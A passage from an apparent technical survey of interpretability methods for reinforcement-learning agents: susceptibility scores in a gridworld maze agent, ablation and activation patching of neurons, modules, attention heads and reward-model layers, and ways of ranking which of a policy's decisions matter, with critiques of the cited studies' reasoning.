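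3. Find each saved policy's regret, overall and from every starting state. In general this means reweighting stored rollouts. If the policy that produced a rollout gave its three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the sampled policy gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, that rollout counts 1.44 times. The ratios multiply, so a 5% difference in each of 64 actions makes one rollout count about 23 times, and a few rollouts can dominate the estimate.

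4. Combine the regrets into a covariance for each component and starting state.

The experiments did not need the reweighting in the third step. The environment is deterministic and has only 14,520 states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly. The scores have not been tested with noisy estimates of regret.

### The cheese-in-the-corner agent

The environment is an open 11-by-11 grid. In most of the runs described here, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and anywhere on the grid in the other 60%. The policy has 197,444 weights in six components: three blocks of convolutional layers, which process the picture of the grid (9,728, 41,632 and 46,240 weights), two feedforward layers (33,024 and 65,792), and a policy head that produces the action scores (1,028).

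Training typically passed through three phases. The coefficients in the table are averages over 25 runs in the stagewise study by Elliott and colleagues. The last column is the standard deviation of the susceptibilities, averaged over ten runs.

| Phase | Behaviour | Learning coefficient | Components that respond most | Spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 30 | Second feedforward layer, policy head | 0.00035 |
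| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | Convolutional blocks | 0.0031 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328 | Convolutional blocks | 0.0119 at the start, 0.0022 at the end |

The coefficient rises each time the regret drops, as the theory predicts. With $n\beta = 1{,}000$, a coefficient of 328 means that the sampled policies have on average 0.33 more regret than the trained one, on a scale where the best possible return is less than 1. In phase 3, the scores therefore describe policies that have lost much of their skill. The samples include such policies because, with so many weights, there are far more bad settings than good ones, even though each bad setting has a low probability.

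The shift from the last layers to the convolutional blocks makes sense because a phase 2 policy has to use the picture, which a phase 1 policy ignores. Component size doesn't explain the shift, since the first convolutional block has only 5% of the weights but was usually the most responsive component in phase 3.

Finer rankings are less stable across runs. In phase 1, the second feedforward layer dominated the variation between starting states in six of the ten runs, and the policy head dominated in the other four. At the start of phase 3, the first convolutional block dominated in eight runs and the second in two.

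The scores also separate groups of starting states. In phase 1, they are largest when the mouse starts below the cheese, to its right, or both. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign of latent geometric understanding. A simpler explanation is that these are almost the only starts from which moving up and left can reach the cheese, and so almost the only ones where disturbing the weights can change the return.

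About twenty other states had noticeable scores in phase 1. In these, the cheese is next to the top-left corner along one wall and the mouse starts along the other, so the policy ends up beside the cheese. When Elliott and colleagues removed these states from training, 67% of 100 runs reached phase 3, compared with 91% of ordinary runs and 89% of runs trained without the mirror-image states at the opposite corner. This is the best evidence that the scores can be informative, although it concerns starting states rather than components.

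### What changes while behaviour stays fixed

When phase 3 begins, the susceptibilities form two clusters. Starts that the phase 2 policy already handled well have low values, and the rest have high ones. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simpler routine for the old cases and builds a more complex one for the new cases.

During phase 3, the clusters merge while the regret hardly changes. The learning coefficient fell in 29 of 30 runs, with a median final value of 36% of its initial value. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network simplifying a fixed policy. The total curvature of the regret at the trained weights is weaker evidence for this interpretation, since it fell in only 19 of the 30 runs.

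The policy may also just be growing more confident. Raising the probability of the right move from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds little return, but more noise is then needed to change the move. The learning coefficient would fall even if the network computed its moves the same way as before. Comparing the action probabilities at the start and end of phase 3 would help separate the two explanations.

Clusters also appeared in runs where the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, so no direction had an advantage. In 79% of 101 such runs, one or two directions had distinctly low scores early in training. Runs with the same initial weights but different rollouts had low scores for the same direction, so the initial weights largely determined which directions scored low. A susceptibility pattern can therefore be specific to one trained network rather than a property of the task.

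### Checking the scores by steering

If the network handles some directions differently, interference should also affect it differently in those directions. Elliott and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a layer's activity. They recorded a layer's activity, moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse, and recorded the activity again. They then added a growing multiple of the difference to the original activity until the policy no longer preferred to move towards the cheese. A multiple of 1 reproduces the mirrored activity exactly, so the preference should normally disappear before the multiple reaches 1.

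In the runs with uniformly placed cheese, the directions with distinctly low susceptibilities were harder to steer. In the second feedforward layer, steering them took a multiple 0.076 higher on average (95% interval 0.054 to 0.098), and the difference was positive in 76% of 79 runs. When Elliott and colleagues added starts with the mouse to the right of the cheese as 30% of the training mixture, "right" became the only low-scoring direction in 77% of 100 runs, compared with about 13% of ordinary runs.

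The steering results support the grouping of directions, but not the ranking of components. The first two convolutional blocks have the largest susceptibilities, yet steering showed a small difference with the wrong sign (−0.025) in the first and no clear difference in the second. Elliott and colleagues did not remove or retrain components to test whether the high-scoring ones mattered more.

The scores also miss some of what steering detects. In runs where half the training episodes had the cheese in the corner, "right" and "down" were 0.25 harder to steer when the susceptibilities singled them out and 0.17 harder when they did not. With uniformly placed cheese, only 2 of 97 runs still had low-scoring directions at the end of training, but the directions singled out earlier were still 0.127 harder to steer.

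The steering results also do not fit the idea of a routine inherited from phase 2. At the end of training, the difference between the two pairs of directions was larger in runs that skipped phase 2 (0.30) than in runs that passed through it (0.18).

### Checking the scores by regret

A second check compared the susceptibilities for each direction with the sampled policies' regret on starts from that direction. Directions with low susceptibilities also tended to have low regret. The average rank correlation within a run was 0.77 in 20 runs with uniformly placed cheese and 0.87 in 30 of the main runs.

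This check is less independent than it seems. Write $A$ for the excess regret $G - G(\theta^*)$ and $D_s$ for $G_s - G$, and let the subscripts "C" and "all" mark averages over the chains that move one component or the whole network. The estimator is then

$$\hat\chi_C(s) = -\,\text{Cov}_C(A, D_s) + \langle A \rangle_C \big(\langle D_s \rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle D_s \rangle_C\big)$$

The second term contains $\langle D_s \rangle_{\text{all}}$, which is how much worse the sampled policies do from $s$ than on average. The regret check measures the same quantity for groups of states, so some correlation is built into the formula. Elliott and colleagues ran separate chains for the check, so the agreement does show that the sampling is repeatable.

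The second term may also explain why the scores have so little variety. Its first factor, $\langle A \rangle_C$, is the component's restricted learning coefficient divided by 1,000. If disturbing one component does much less damage than disturbing the whole network, the second factor is nearly the same for every component. Each score is then roughly the product of one number for the component and one for the state. The scores do have nearly this form, since a single pattern explains about 90% or more of their variance in phases 2 and 3. Elliott and colleagues say the meaning of this pattern across states is unclear.

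The shrinking scores in phase 3 fit the same explanation. If both factors fall to 36% of their initial values, their product falls about 7.7-fold, close to the measured average drop of 7.1-fold. Reporting the two terms separately would show whether the second dominates. If it does, ranking components by susceptibility adds little to ranking them by restricted learning coefficient.

### What a score means

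Elliott and colleagues interpret a positive susceptibility as a sign that making the starting state more common would increase the component's effective complexity, and a negative susceptibility as a sign that it would reduce that complexity. Susceptibility doesn't measure how much return the policy would lose without the component. A component could have a susceptibility near zero for every starting state and still be necessary, if its contribution to complexity is the same whichever starting state becomes more common.

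Even the interpretation of a susceptibility as a change in complexity is only approximate. For example, suppose a policy has one weight $w$ and regret $w^2$, and the regret from one starting state is $2w^2$. Making that state more common makes the regret rise faster away from its minimum but leaves the learning coefficient at 1/2. The covariance formula still gives a negative score, because it uses the original regret even though the task has changed. Elliott and colleagues argue that the omitted term, which accounts for the change in regret, is less important when $n\beta$ is large, but in this example it exactly cancels the covariance.

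The score also depends on the sampler. In the stagewise study, Elliott and colleagues describe three ways for the sampling to fail:

- If the pull towards the trained weights is weak, $n\beta$ is high and the steps are small, the sampler trains the policy further, and the samples beat the policy they should describe.
- If the pull is weak, $n\beta$ is low and the steps are large, the samples drift until they are no better than a generic policy.
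- If the pull is strong and $n\beta$ is low, the samples stay so close that noise swamps the differences in regret.

They chose settings that gave well-behaved learning coefficients and reused them for susceptibilities, without systematically checking whether the clusters also appear under other settings. The clusters depend on the reference task. When they scored the same networks from the main runs as if the cheese were equally likely to be anywhere, the phase 3 clusters did not appear consistently.

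The distribution over nearby policies is an idealization, and nobody has worked out how closely gradient-based training follows it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that the framework does not compare its predicted responses with what happens when training continues, so it cannot show whether a response is reproducible.

### Larger models

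The largest related experiment is on a reward model, a network that scores responses and supplies the reward for training a language model. Wang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter reward model that favoured long and heavily formatted answers. They calculated how its losses on a benchmark would respond to each of 74,508 training examples, reweighted the examples accordingly, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where the better answer was. They intended this trade-off, and overall accuracy barely changed.

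Susceptibilities can therefore guide a useful intervention on a large network. But that reward model learned from fixed examples, and the scores tracked its benchmark losses rather than its components. Elliott and colleagues informally tried the same kind of intervention on the gridworld agent by changing its starting states, but did not get clear results.

For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the changed task could be a different mix of prompts or different rewards. Each sampled policy would need new or reweighted rollouts, whereas a supervised model needs only its loss on stored text. Elliott and colleagues expect this to require a substitute for regret that takes less computation, such as a learned estimate of the return. It is unknown whether the scores would still identify the same components with such a substitute.

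## Removing neurons, heads and modules

Elliott and colleagues scored the gridworld agent's components without removing any of them, so it remains unknown whether the agent needs the high-scoring ones. Ablation tests this directly by disabling a component of a trained policy, running the policy, and measuring how much return it loses.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a component $C$, such as a neuron, an attention head, a module or an input.
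2. Choose a replacement value $v$ and substitute it for the component's output at every step.
3. Run the altered policy, $\pi_{C \leftarrow v}$, for enough episodes to average out chance.
4. Subtract its average return from that of the intact policy:

$$I(C) = J(\pi) - J(\pi_{C \leftarrow v})$$

The second step takes the most judgement, because different replacements test different things.

### What to put in the component's place

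Suppose the activity $a$ of a neuron in a CartPole policy rises from 4 to 6 as the pole leans from left to right, with an average of 5. The policy pushes right with probability $\text{sigmoid}(a - 5)$. The table shows what each common replacement for $a$ does when the pole leans right.

| Replacement | Activity | Probability of pushing right | What the policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 69% | Nothing |
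| Zero | 0 | 0.7% | The information about the pole and the constant level of 5 |
| The neuron's average | 5 | 50% | The information about the pole |
| Its value when the pole leans left | 4.2 | 31% | The correct information, in exchange for wrong information |

Zeroing the neuron makes the policy push left almost every time. Zeroing would have the same effect if the neuron always had the value 5 and so carried no information. A large loss after zeroing therefore doesn't show that a neuron carries information about the state. A loss after replacing the neuron's value with its average is much better evidence. Inserting the neuron's value from another state, which researchers call activation patching, also tests whether the information changes the action in the expected direction.

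Results from the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, show that zeroing neurons can be misleading. An agent that always presses "up" gets about 65% of the best possible score without looking at the screen. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that scored 20.8 with five active neurons in its first trainable layer. Zeroing those neurons cut the score to 0, which the paper presents as proof of a real information bottleneck. But zeroing the active neurons in the next layer raised the score to 22.4.

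Both ablations stop the screen from affecting the policy, so it almost certainly repeats one action. The remaining constants apparently favour "up" in one case and a useless action in the other. The score of 0 is therefore not evidence that the agent used information from the screen. Neuron activity is no better evidence, since another Freeway agent had four active neurons and lost only 0.1 points without them.

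Replacing a component's output with any fixed or sampled value can also put the network into internal states that never occurred in training. If the outputs of two neurons always sum to 10, zeroing one creates a combination that the later layers were not trained on. Using the average can have the same effect, because a neuron that always outputs either 0 or 10 can average 5, a value it never outputs. The drop in return then partly reflects how the later layers respond to unfamiliar input, not only how much the policy needed the component.

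### Mistakes in familiar states and in new ones

Ablation can change the action in a given state, and through those actions it can change which states come next. An exact identity relates the lost return to both effects. Let $A_\pi(s, a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the intact policy, minus the return from following the intact policy throughout. For an altered policy $\pi'$,

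$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the average is over rollouts of the altered policy. Averaging over the intact policy's states instead counts only the mistakes that the altered policy makes in familiar situations.

For example, suppose an intact CartPole policy keeps the pole up for 200 steps. In the states the intact policy visits, the altered policy errs on 2% of steps, and each error lowers the score by 0.5 points on average if the intact policy then takes over. Errors in these states lower it by 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2 points in total. But if the altered policy drifts into positions where it errs half the time and drops the pole after 60 steps, it loses 140 points, 138 of them due to the change in states.

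*How Do You Act?* is an early study in which the two effects are hard to separate. In 2020, the researchers knew of no earlier work that used ablation to interpret deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained one agent for each of three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. Each policy network had layers of 400 and 300 units. The researchers zeroed blocks of neighbouring units covering 5% to 90% of a layer, moving each block along the layer ten units at a time.

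Damage to the first layer mostly hurt the two tasks that involve swinging up, while damage to the second mostly hurt the two that involve a cart. The researchers concluded that the first layer represents the swing-up and the second represents control of the cart. However, they studied three separately trained networks, with only one agent per task, so the layers might have different roles in another set of agents.

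Some removals raised the return. The study suggests that certain units compete and that removing one side resolves the conflict. The increases could also be due to chance, because each removal's score apparently comes from a single episode.

The researchers also recorded the damaged networks' activity. In one failed run, the agent dropped the pole, which then spun at high speed until the episode ended. During this run, activity in the second layer followed a ring that never occurred in the intact network. The researchers interpret such departures from the intact network's activity as the link between damage and failure. But the intact network might show the same ring if it were given the states of a spinning pole. Feeding it the states from the failed episode would show how much of the difference comes from the missing units.

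When the environment is small and fully known, an experimenter can calculate how removing a component affects the return without running any episodes. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a benchmark built from about 17,000 records of intensive-care patients. The model has 716 patient states, each described by 47 measurements, and 25 treatments that combine five doses of intravenous fluid with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives.

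COOL-MC is a tool that combines reinforcement learning with model checking, a method for calculating exact probabilities in a formal model. Gross removed one input at a time by setting its outgoing weights to zero. COOL-MC then determined which treatment the altered policy would choose in every state it could reach, including any new states the alteration led to, and calculated the probability of survival without sampling noise.

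The intact policy's survival probability was 87.51%, the best that any policy can achieve in this model. The worst possible policy gets 63.3%, so removing an input can lower survival by at most about 24 percentage points. Removing the total fluid dose given in the previous four hours caused the largest drop. Gross also shuffled each input's values between states and measured how much the choice of treatment changed, which tests the effect on actions in fixed states. The previous fluid dose ranked first in 93.4% of states, so both kinds of test identify the same input as most important.

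Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The policy's dependence on the previous dose is well supported, but the dosing rule is less certain. The policy began by imitating an optimal policy on a fixed list of 716 states, and it could be using the previous dose only to tell those states apart. Also, unless the inputs are rescaled, a zero for the previous dose means that the patient received no fluid, so setting it to zero changes the information the network receives instead of removing it.

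The result is also exact only if every transition probability is known. COOL-MC needs a discrete set of actions and a policy that depends only on the current state, and it cannot handle very large models. However, the same calculation would work for a hidden neuron as well as for an input.

### The Pong agent with three active neurons

One striking ablation was done on the Pong player introduced earlier. Its first trainable layer has 64 neurons, but only three are active, and the rest of the network gets nearly all its information about the screen from them. The Fisher discriminant ratio (a different quantity from Fisher information) compares how much a neuron's average activity differs between actions with how much its activity varies within one action.

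| Neuron | Fisher discriminant ratio | Correlation with the critic's estimate | Share of the estimate's variance that a straight line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 | 0.264 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 | 0.077 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 | 0.267 |

Neuron 54 hardly distinguishes the actions, yet removing it cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4. The agent still won on average, but by a smaller margin. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains the drop by describing neuron 54 as a value encoder, a neuron that mainly helps the critic estimate the return.

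That could explain why training produced the neuron, since the policy and the critic both shape these shared layers, but it can't explain the lost points, because the critic doesn't control the paddle.

The evidence that the neuron encodes value is also weak. Its correlation with the critic's estimate is 0.516, barely higher than the 0.513 for neuron 42, which the paper assigns to action selection. The paper also reports that a small network given the activities of all three neurons explains 99.3% of the variance in the critic's estimate. But the critic calculates its estimate from this layer, where the other 61 neurons are nearly inactive, so a flexible enough model should be able to predict the estimate from these three whatever each one does.

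A neuron can be essential to a policy even if its activity doesn't help tell actions apart. Suppose one neuron's activity is the gap between ball and paddle plus the paddle's height, and a second neuron's activity is the height alone. The policy subtracts the second from the first to get the gap. If the gap doesn't depend on the height, the second neuron's activity is unrelated to the right action, so its ratio is close to zero. But if that neuron is removed, the height is no longer subtracted, and the policy responds to a high paddle as if the gap were large.

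Neuron 54 might instead supply a constant that the next layer relies on, as in the CartPole example. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average would distinguish these explanations, because the score would recover if the policy needed only the constant and stay low if it needed the activity to vary.

Part of the drop may also come from the agent reaching states it did not see in training. It trained on a version of Pong without added randomness, and such agents can be fragile even with all their neurons intact. The same paper tested three Breakout agents, also trained without randomness, in a game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. Two of their scores fell from 351 and 303 points to 26, although no neurons had been removed. A few changed actions could likewise lead the Pong agent into unfamiliar states. Comparing its actions with and without neuron 54 on recorded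 states would show how many decisions depend on the neuron.

In other Pong agents, removing all the active neurons in this layer always gave −21, the worst possible score. The paper tracked three of these agents through 47 checkpoints and found that the score was −21 even at the earliest one, after 5 million training steps. It concludes that the active neurons were already necessary before the agents improved. But at that stage the agents played close to the level of random play and had almost no points to lose, so the ablation can't show that the neurons were already necessary for skilled play.

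### Detecting modules and changing their weights

Testing every neuron is impractical in a large network, and single neurons often have no clear role. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) therefore looked for groups of neurons that work together. To make such groups more likely, they first gave each neuron a position and penalized strong connections, with a higher penalty for longer ones. They also moved neurons within their layers during training to shorten the important connections.

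They then used the Louvain algorithm, which groups nodes that connect to one another more strongly than chance would predict. An added step merges groups as long as this improves the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the share of a group's connection weight that stays inside the group. The other is how well the groups match a separate division based on which neurons' activities rise and fall together.

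The policies move through small grids to reach a particular key or to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the three networks that Soligo and colleagues examined closely, each module mostly controlled movement along one axis. They tested this by setting all of a module's weights to −50 to disable it, or by flipping the signs of all its weights to make it act wrongly. The table gives the success rate over 10,000 episodes.

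| Network | Axis of the module | Intact | Weights set to −50 | Signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in three dimensions | Forward/backward | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| | Left/right | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| | Up/down | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Key, strong penalty | Up/down | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| | Left/right | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Key, weak penalty | Up/down | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| | Left/right | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

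The changes in movement support the roles assigned to the modules. In the strongly penalized key network, disabling the up/down module cut the share of up and down moves from 51% to 2%. These changes are more informative than the success rates alone because they show which behaviour each module controls.

The success rates are a poor basis for ranking the modules, because disabling and flipping identified different modules as the most damaging in two of the three networks. Soligo and colleagues report that flipping does more harm than disabling, but the table shows this for only the first two of the three networks.

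Setting weights to −50 also does more than remove a component. It probably takes the weights far outside their usual range, and a large negative weight multiplied by a negative input gives a large positive signal. Soligo and colleagues themselves suggest that changing activity instead of weights may work better, especially in networks whose modules are less separate.

They also confuse effects per action with effects per episode. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module did not raise the share of actions that end in failure, and they infer that the remaining modules still make good decisions. In the three-dimensional network, disabling the forward/backward module lowered that share from about 9% to 2.4%. But the average episode grew from under 3 steps to about 25, according to the same action counts, and the share of episodes that failed, including those that ran out of time, rose from 23%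 to 60%. The damaged agent mostly wandered, and each step it wandered counted as an action without a failure.

These modules come from policies trained to have them. This training had reduced the return by between 0.8% and 12.5% at the point where modules appeared. Ordinary policies may not divide as neatly.

Soligo and colleagues also trained a small Pong policy and noticed strong connections from the input that gives the opponent's position. New policies trained without that input could still win every game. An input that a trained policy appears to use heavily can therefore be unnecessary for learning the task.

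### Attention heads after two kinds of training

In a language model, researchers can ask whether reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning leave a task dependent on the same attention heads. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the two on a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer science questions. They gave each head $h$ a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1 and mixed its activity on one question with its activity on an altered version:

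$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\, a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\, a_h^{\text{source}}$$

The next step was to search for the circuit, the smallest set of heads whose replacement makes the model give the altered question's answer.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the original circuit's heads included | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 of 576 | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | About 265 | 52% | 46% |
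| After reinforcement learning | About 296 | About 68% | 51% |

Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves more of the original circuit than fine-tuning does. The last column, calculated from the circuit sizes, makes the percentages less impressive, because two circuits that each contain half of all heads will overlap substantially by chance. The model after reinforcement learning still exceeds chance by about 17 points, compared with 6 for the fine-tuned model. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much of the remaining mismatch comes from the search itself.

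According to the methods section, reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, not the original. If so, the higher overlap would mean that reinforcement learning restored heads that fine-tuning had displaced from the circuit, rather than preserved them.

The study also scored heads one at a time. A head's necessity is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the experimenters disrupt that head, and its sufficiency is how much of the behaviour returns when they keep only that head. Supervised fine-tuning produced a cluster of heads that scored high on both. After reinforcement learning, the scores stayed closer to the original model's, and no small group of heads stood out. A head's necessity was almost uncorrelated with how much its mask value changed in training (−0.125 after fine-tuning and 0.022 after reinforcement learning).

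All these scores are based on the probability of an answer to a fixed question. They don't show how removing a head would affect a long response, where an early change can alter everything the model writes afterwards. The study covers only one model and a narrow set of tasks.

### Two warnings from reward models

Some of the clearest comparisons between ablation methods come from reward models. Unlike a policy, a reward model scores a finished response and takes no actions, so ablating part of it can't lead it into new states. The comparisons therefore apply only to effects inside the network.

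One warning concerns attribution, which takes less computation than ablation because it needs no altered runs. The reward $r$ is a weighted sum of the network's final activity, and that activity is itself the sum of what every module added. If module $m$ added $c_m$ to the initial activity $h_0$, then

$$r = b + w^\top h_0 + \sum_m w^\top c_m$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the output and $b$ is a constant. Each module's attribution is its term in this sum, and together the terms account for the whole reward.

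*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these scores with activation patching in two reward models of about 8 billion parameters. Patching replaced a module's activity on a good response with its activity on a worse one. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, so high attribution did not predict a large patching effect. The table shows the top modules for one pair of responses in the first model, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

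| Rank | By attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward, layer 31 (5.60) | Feed-forward, layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | Feed-forward, layer 30 (1.90) | Feed-forward, layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | Feed-forward, layer 29 (0.91) | Attention, layer 0 (6.09) |

Much of the disagreement is expected. Attribution measures only what a module adds directly to the final sum, whereas a change in layer 0 passes through all the later layers. Nadaf also suggests that late modules have little effect when patched because parallel paths compensate for them. This can't explain the result for layer 31, since no later layer is left to compensate. Layer 31's feed-forward module may add nearly the same amount for both responses, or the swap may have misaligned two responses of different lengths.

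The patching scores are also questionable. Replacing the whole network's activity would change the good response's reward to that of the worse one, a difference that averaged 6.4 across 200 pairs of this type. Yet patching one module changed the reward by 30.31, which suggests that mixing activity from two responses created an internal state unlike either.

Nadaf's software checks for this by measuring how far the patched activity is from normal activity, relative to normal variation, and flagging extreme cases. The correlations above come from ordinary patching, and each is an average over only three pairs of responses. They show that attribution can't be assumed to substitute for patching, but they don't establish how often the two disagree.

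Results can also depend on the replacement value. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses or both. They found that replacing neurons' activations with their averages gave much more variable results across models than zeroing them, so they used zeroing throughout. Lower variance doesn't make zeroing the better test, because the models may really differ in how much they need the information in those neurons, and zeroing could hide this by adding a large disturbance to all of them.

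The neurons chosen for removal were the 10% with the highest average activity. Zeroing them did more damage than zeroing random neurons, but part of that difference is likely due to the selection method, because zeroing moves the most active neurons farthest from their usual level.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that removing "harmlessness" neurons improved performance on some helpfulness tests, and they conclude that such neurons suppress the opposite goal. General damage to the models could produce much of this pattern. The harmless models' accuracy fell from 98.67% to about 71% on pairs of responses where they should prefer a refusal, and rose from 5.76% to about 33% on pairs where they should prefer an answer. Both figures moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Zeroing an equally disruptive set of unrelated neurons would show whether the improvement is specific to the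 selected ones.

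## Ranking the decisions a policy makes

Removing a neuron can change a policy's choices in many states at once, so the lost return doesn't show which choices mattered. Another approach leaves the network intact and overrides its choice in particular states. Pouget and colleagues introduced such a method in 2020, adapting it from software testing, where programmers look for a bug by comparing which lines run in failing and passing tests.

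### From failed runs to a score

The experimenter first picks a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a definition of success, such as keeping the CartPole pole up for all 200 steps. The experimenter then runs the policy thousands of times, replacing some of its decisions with the default action. When a run first reaches a state, a random draw determines whether the agent takes the default action there for the rest of that run, with a probability of 40% in CartPole and 20% in the other environments. In large environments, similar states count as one because otherwise few would recur.

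Suppose that 100 runs pass through each of two places in a maze, and that 40 of the 100 fail.

| Place | Default, failed | Default, succeeded | Policy's action, failed | Policy's action, succeeded | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 16 | 4 | 24 | 56 | 0.57 |
| Corridor | 8 | 12 | 32 | 48 | 0.28 |

The score is the Ochiai formula, one of four that Pouget and colleagues use. It divides the failures under the default action by the square root of all failures times all uses of the default:

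$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{(16 + 24)(16 + 4)}} = 0.57$$

In the corridor, 40% of runs fail whichever action the agent takes, so the decision there makes no difference. At the corner, the default action raises the failure rate from the overall 40% to 80%. Rare states can score misleadingly high. If only one run reached a state, and the agent took the default action there and failed, the state scores 1, the maximum.

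The paper's printed definitions treat the policy's own action as the suspect line of code, which would rank the corridor above the corner. But its maze maps show turns as more important than straight stretches, so the definitions probably contain a notation error.

### Keeping only the top decisions

To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's choices in the top-ranked states, used the default action everywhere else, and measured the return. The table shows how much of the policy they had to keep to recover 90% of its original performance. MiniGrid is a small maze with one gap in a wall, and the last four rows are Atari games.

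| Environment | States kept | Steps on which the policy chose | States kept, random ranking | Steps, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 65% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 79% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 100% | 99% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Measuring pruned policies by the share of states kept makes them look simpler than they are, because those states tend to be the ones the agent visits most. Pruning succeeded in 17 of 23 Atari games, but in 13 of those 17 the policy still chose the action on at least 84% of steps. The comparison also slightly favours the method, because it uses the best of the four formulas at each point but has no similar selection for the random ranking. The results for CartPole and Pong are still convincing despite these two problems.

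In the other six games, the pruned policies never recovered 90% of the performance. One cause is that the agent takes the default action in states that never came up during the ranking. In Boxing, such states made up 75% of those visited.

The CartPole ranking also separated behavior learned early in training from behavior learned later. A policy from early in training, which kept the pole up for 97 steps on average, agreed with the finished policy on about 64% of actions overall but on 80% in the highest-ranked tenth of states.

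### Changing one decision or many

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) scores each decision in units of return. The score is the expected return when the policy takes its usual action, minus the average return when it takes a random action at that moment and then continues as usual. If the three available actions lead to returns of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the policy usually takes the first, the average is 0.6 and the decision scores 0.3. In twenty mazes with lava, pruning by this score worked about as well as pruning by the earlier method.

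Pouget and colleagues assign their overrides at random, as in a clinical trial, so their comparisons are causal, although the later paper calls their score statistical and its own causal. The more important difference is that the later method tests a decision with the rest of the policy intact, while Pouget and colleagues test it with many other decisions also overridden.

Levin and Chockler (2023) later went further towards testing decisions together in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*. They argue that a single decision seldom matters much, and rank groups of states that tend to affect success jointly. Their group ranking clearly outperformed the single-state ranking in the Atari games Bowling and Krull, but results elsewhere were mixed.

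*RICE* (Cheng, Wu et al., 2024) trains a second network to decide when to replace the policy's action with a random one. This network receives the usual reward plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each replacement, so it learns to replace the actions that matter least. A state's importance is the probability that the network keeps the policy's action. The bonus acts as a threshold, because replacing an action increases the network's expected total only if it lowers the expected return by less than $\alpha$. An ideal network would therefore give nearly every state a score of 0 or 1, and finer differences between scores may reflect the network's training more than the policy.

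Cheng and colleagues use the scores to improve the policy by restarting training from a mixture of ordinary starting states and high-scoring ones. This improved policies more than restarting from randomly chosen states did, which is some evidence that the scores are useful.

### Critical for acting or for learning

Researchers define a critical state in several ways. *Know your Trajectory* (2025), which aims to explain the behaviour of trained agents, starts from an older measure, the gap between the returns of the best and worst actions. Two papers on training multi-turn language-model agents use other definitions. *CARL* (2025) uses the entropy of the policy's choice of action, a measure of its uncertainty, because estimating returns by sampling takes too much computation. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) calls a state critical if the distribution of the return differs between actions the policy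 might take, and routine otherwise.

These definitions disagree even in simple cases. Each state below offers two actions.

| State | Probabilities | Returns | Best minus worst | Loss from acting randomly | Entropy | *Drowning in Routine* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff edge, policy always steps back | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits | Routine |
| Choice between synonyms | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Routine |
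| Fork the policy hasn't learned | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | Critical |

The policy's performance depends on its decision at the cliff edge, even though it has nothing left to learn there. It still has much to learn at the fork, where choosing at random would lose nothing. Entropy is high at the fork but also for the synonyms, so it is a risky substitute for a measured effect on return. *Know your Trajectory* does the opposite of *CARL* by giving more weight to states where the policy is decisive, which suits explaining a finished policy better than training one.

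### The default action and the size of the change

A decision is important only relative to an alternative. If the default action in CartPole were always to push right, decisions would matter more when the pole leans left, because pushing right would then make it fall. A default of repeating the previous action treats both sides alike.

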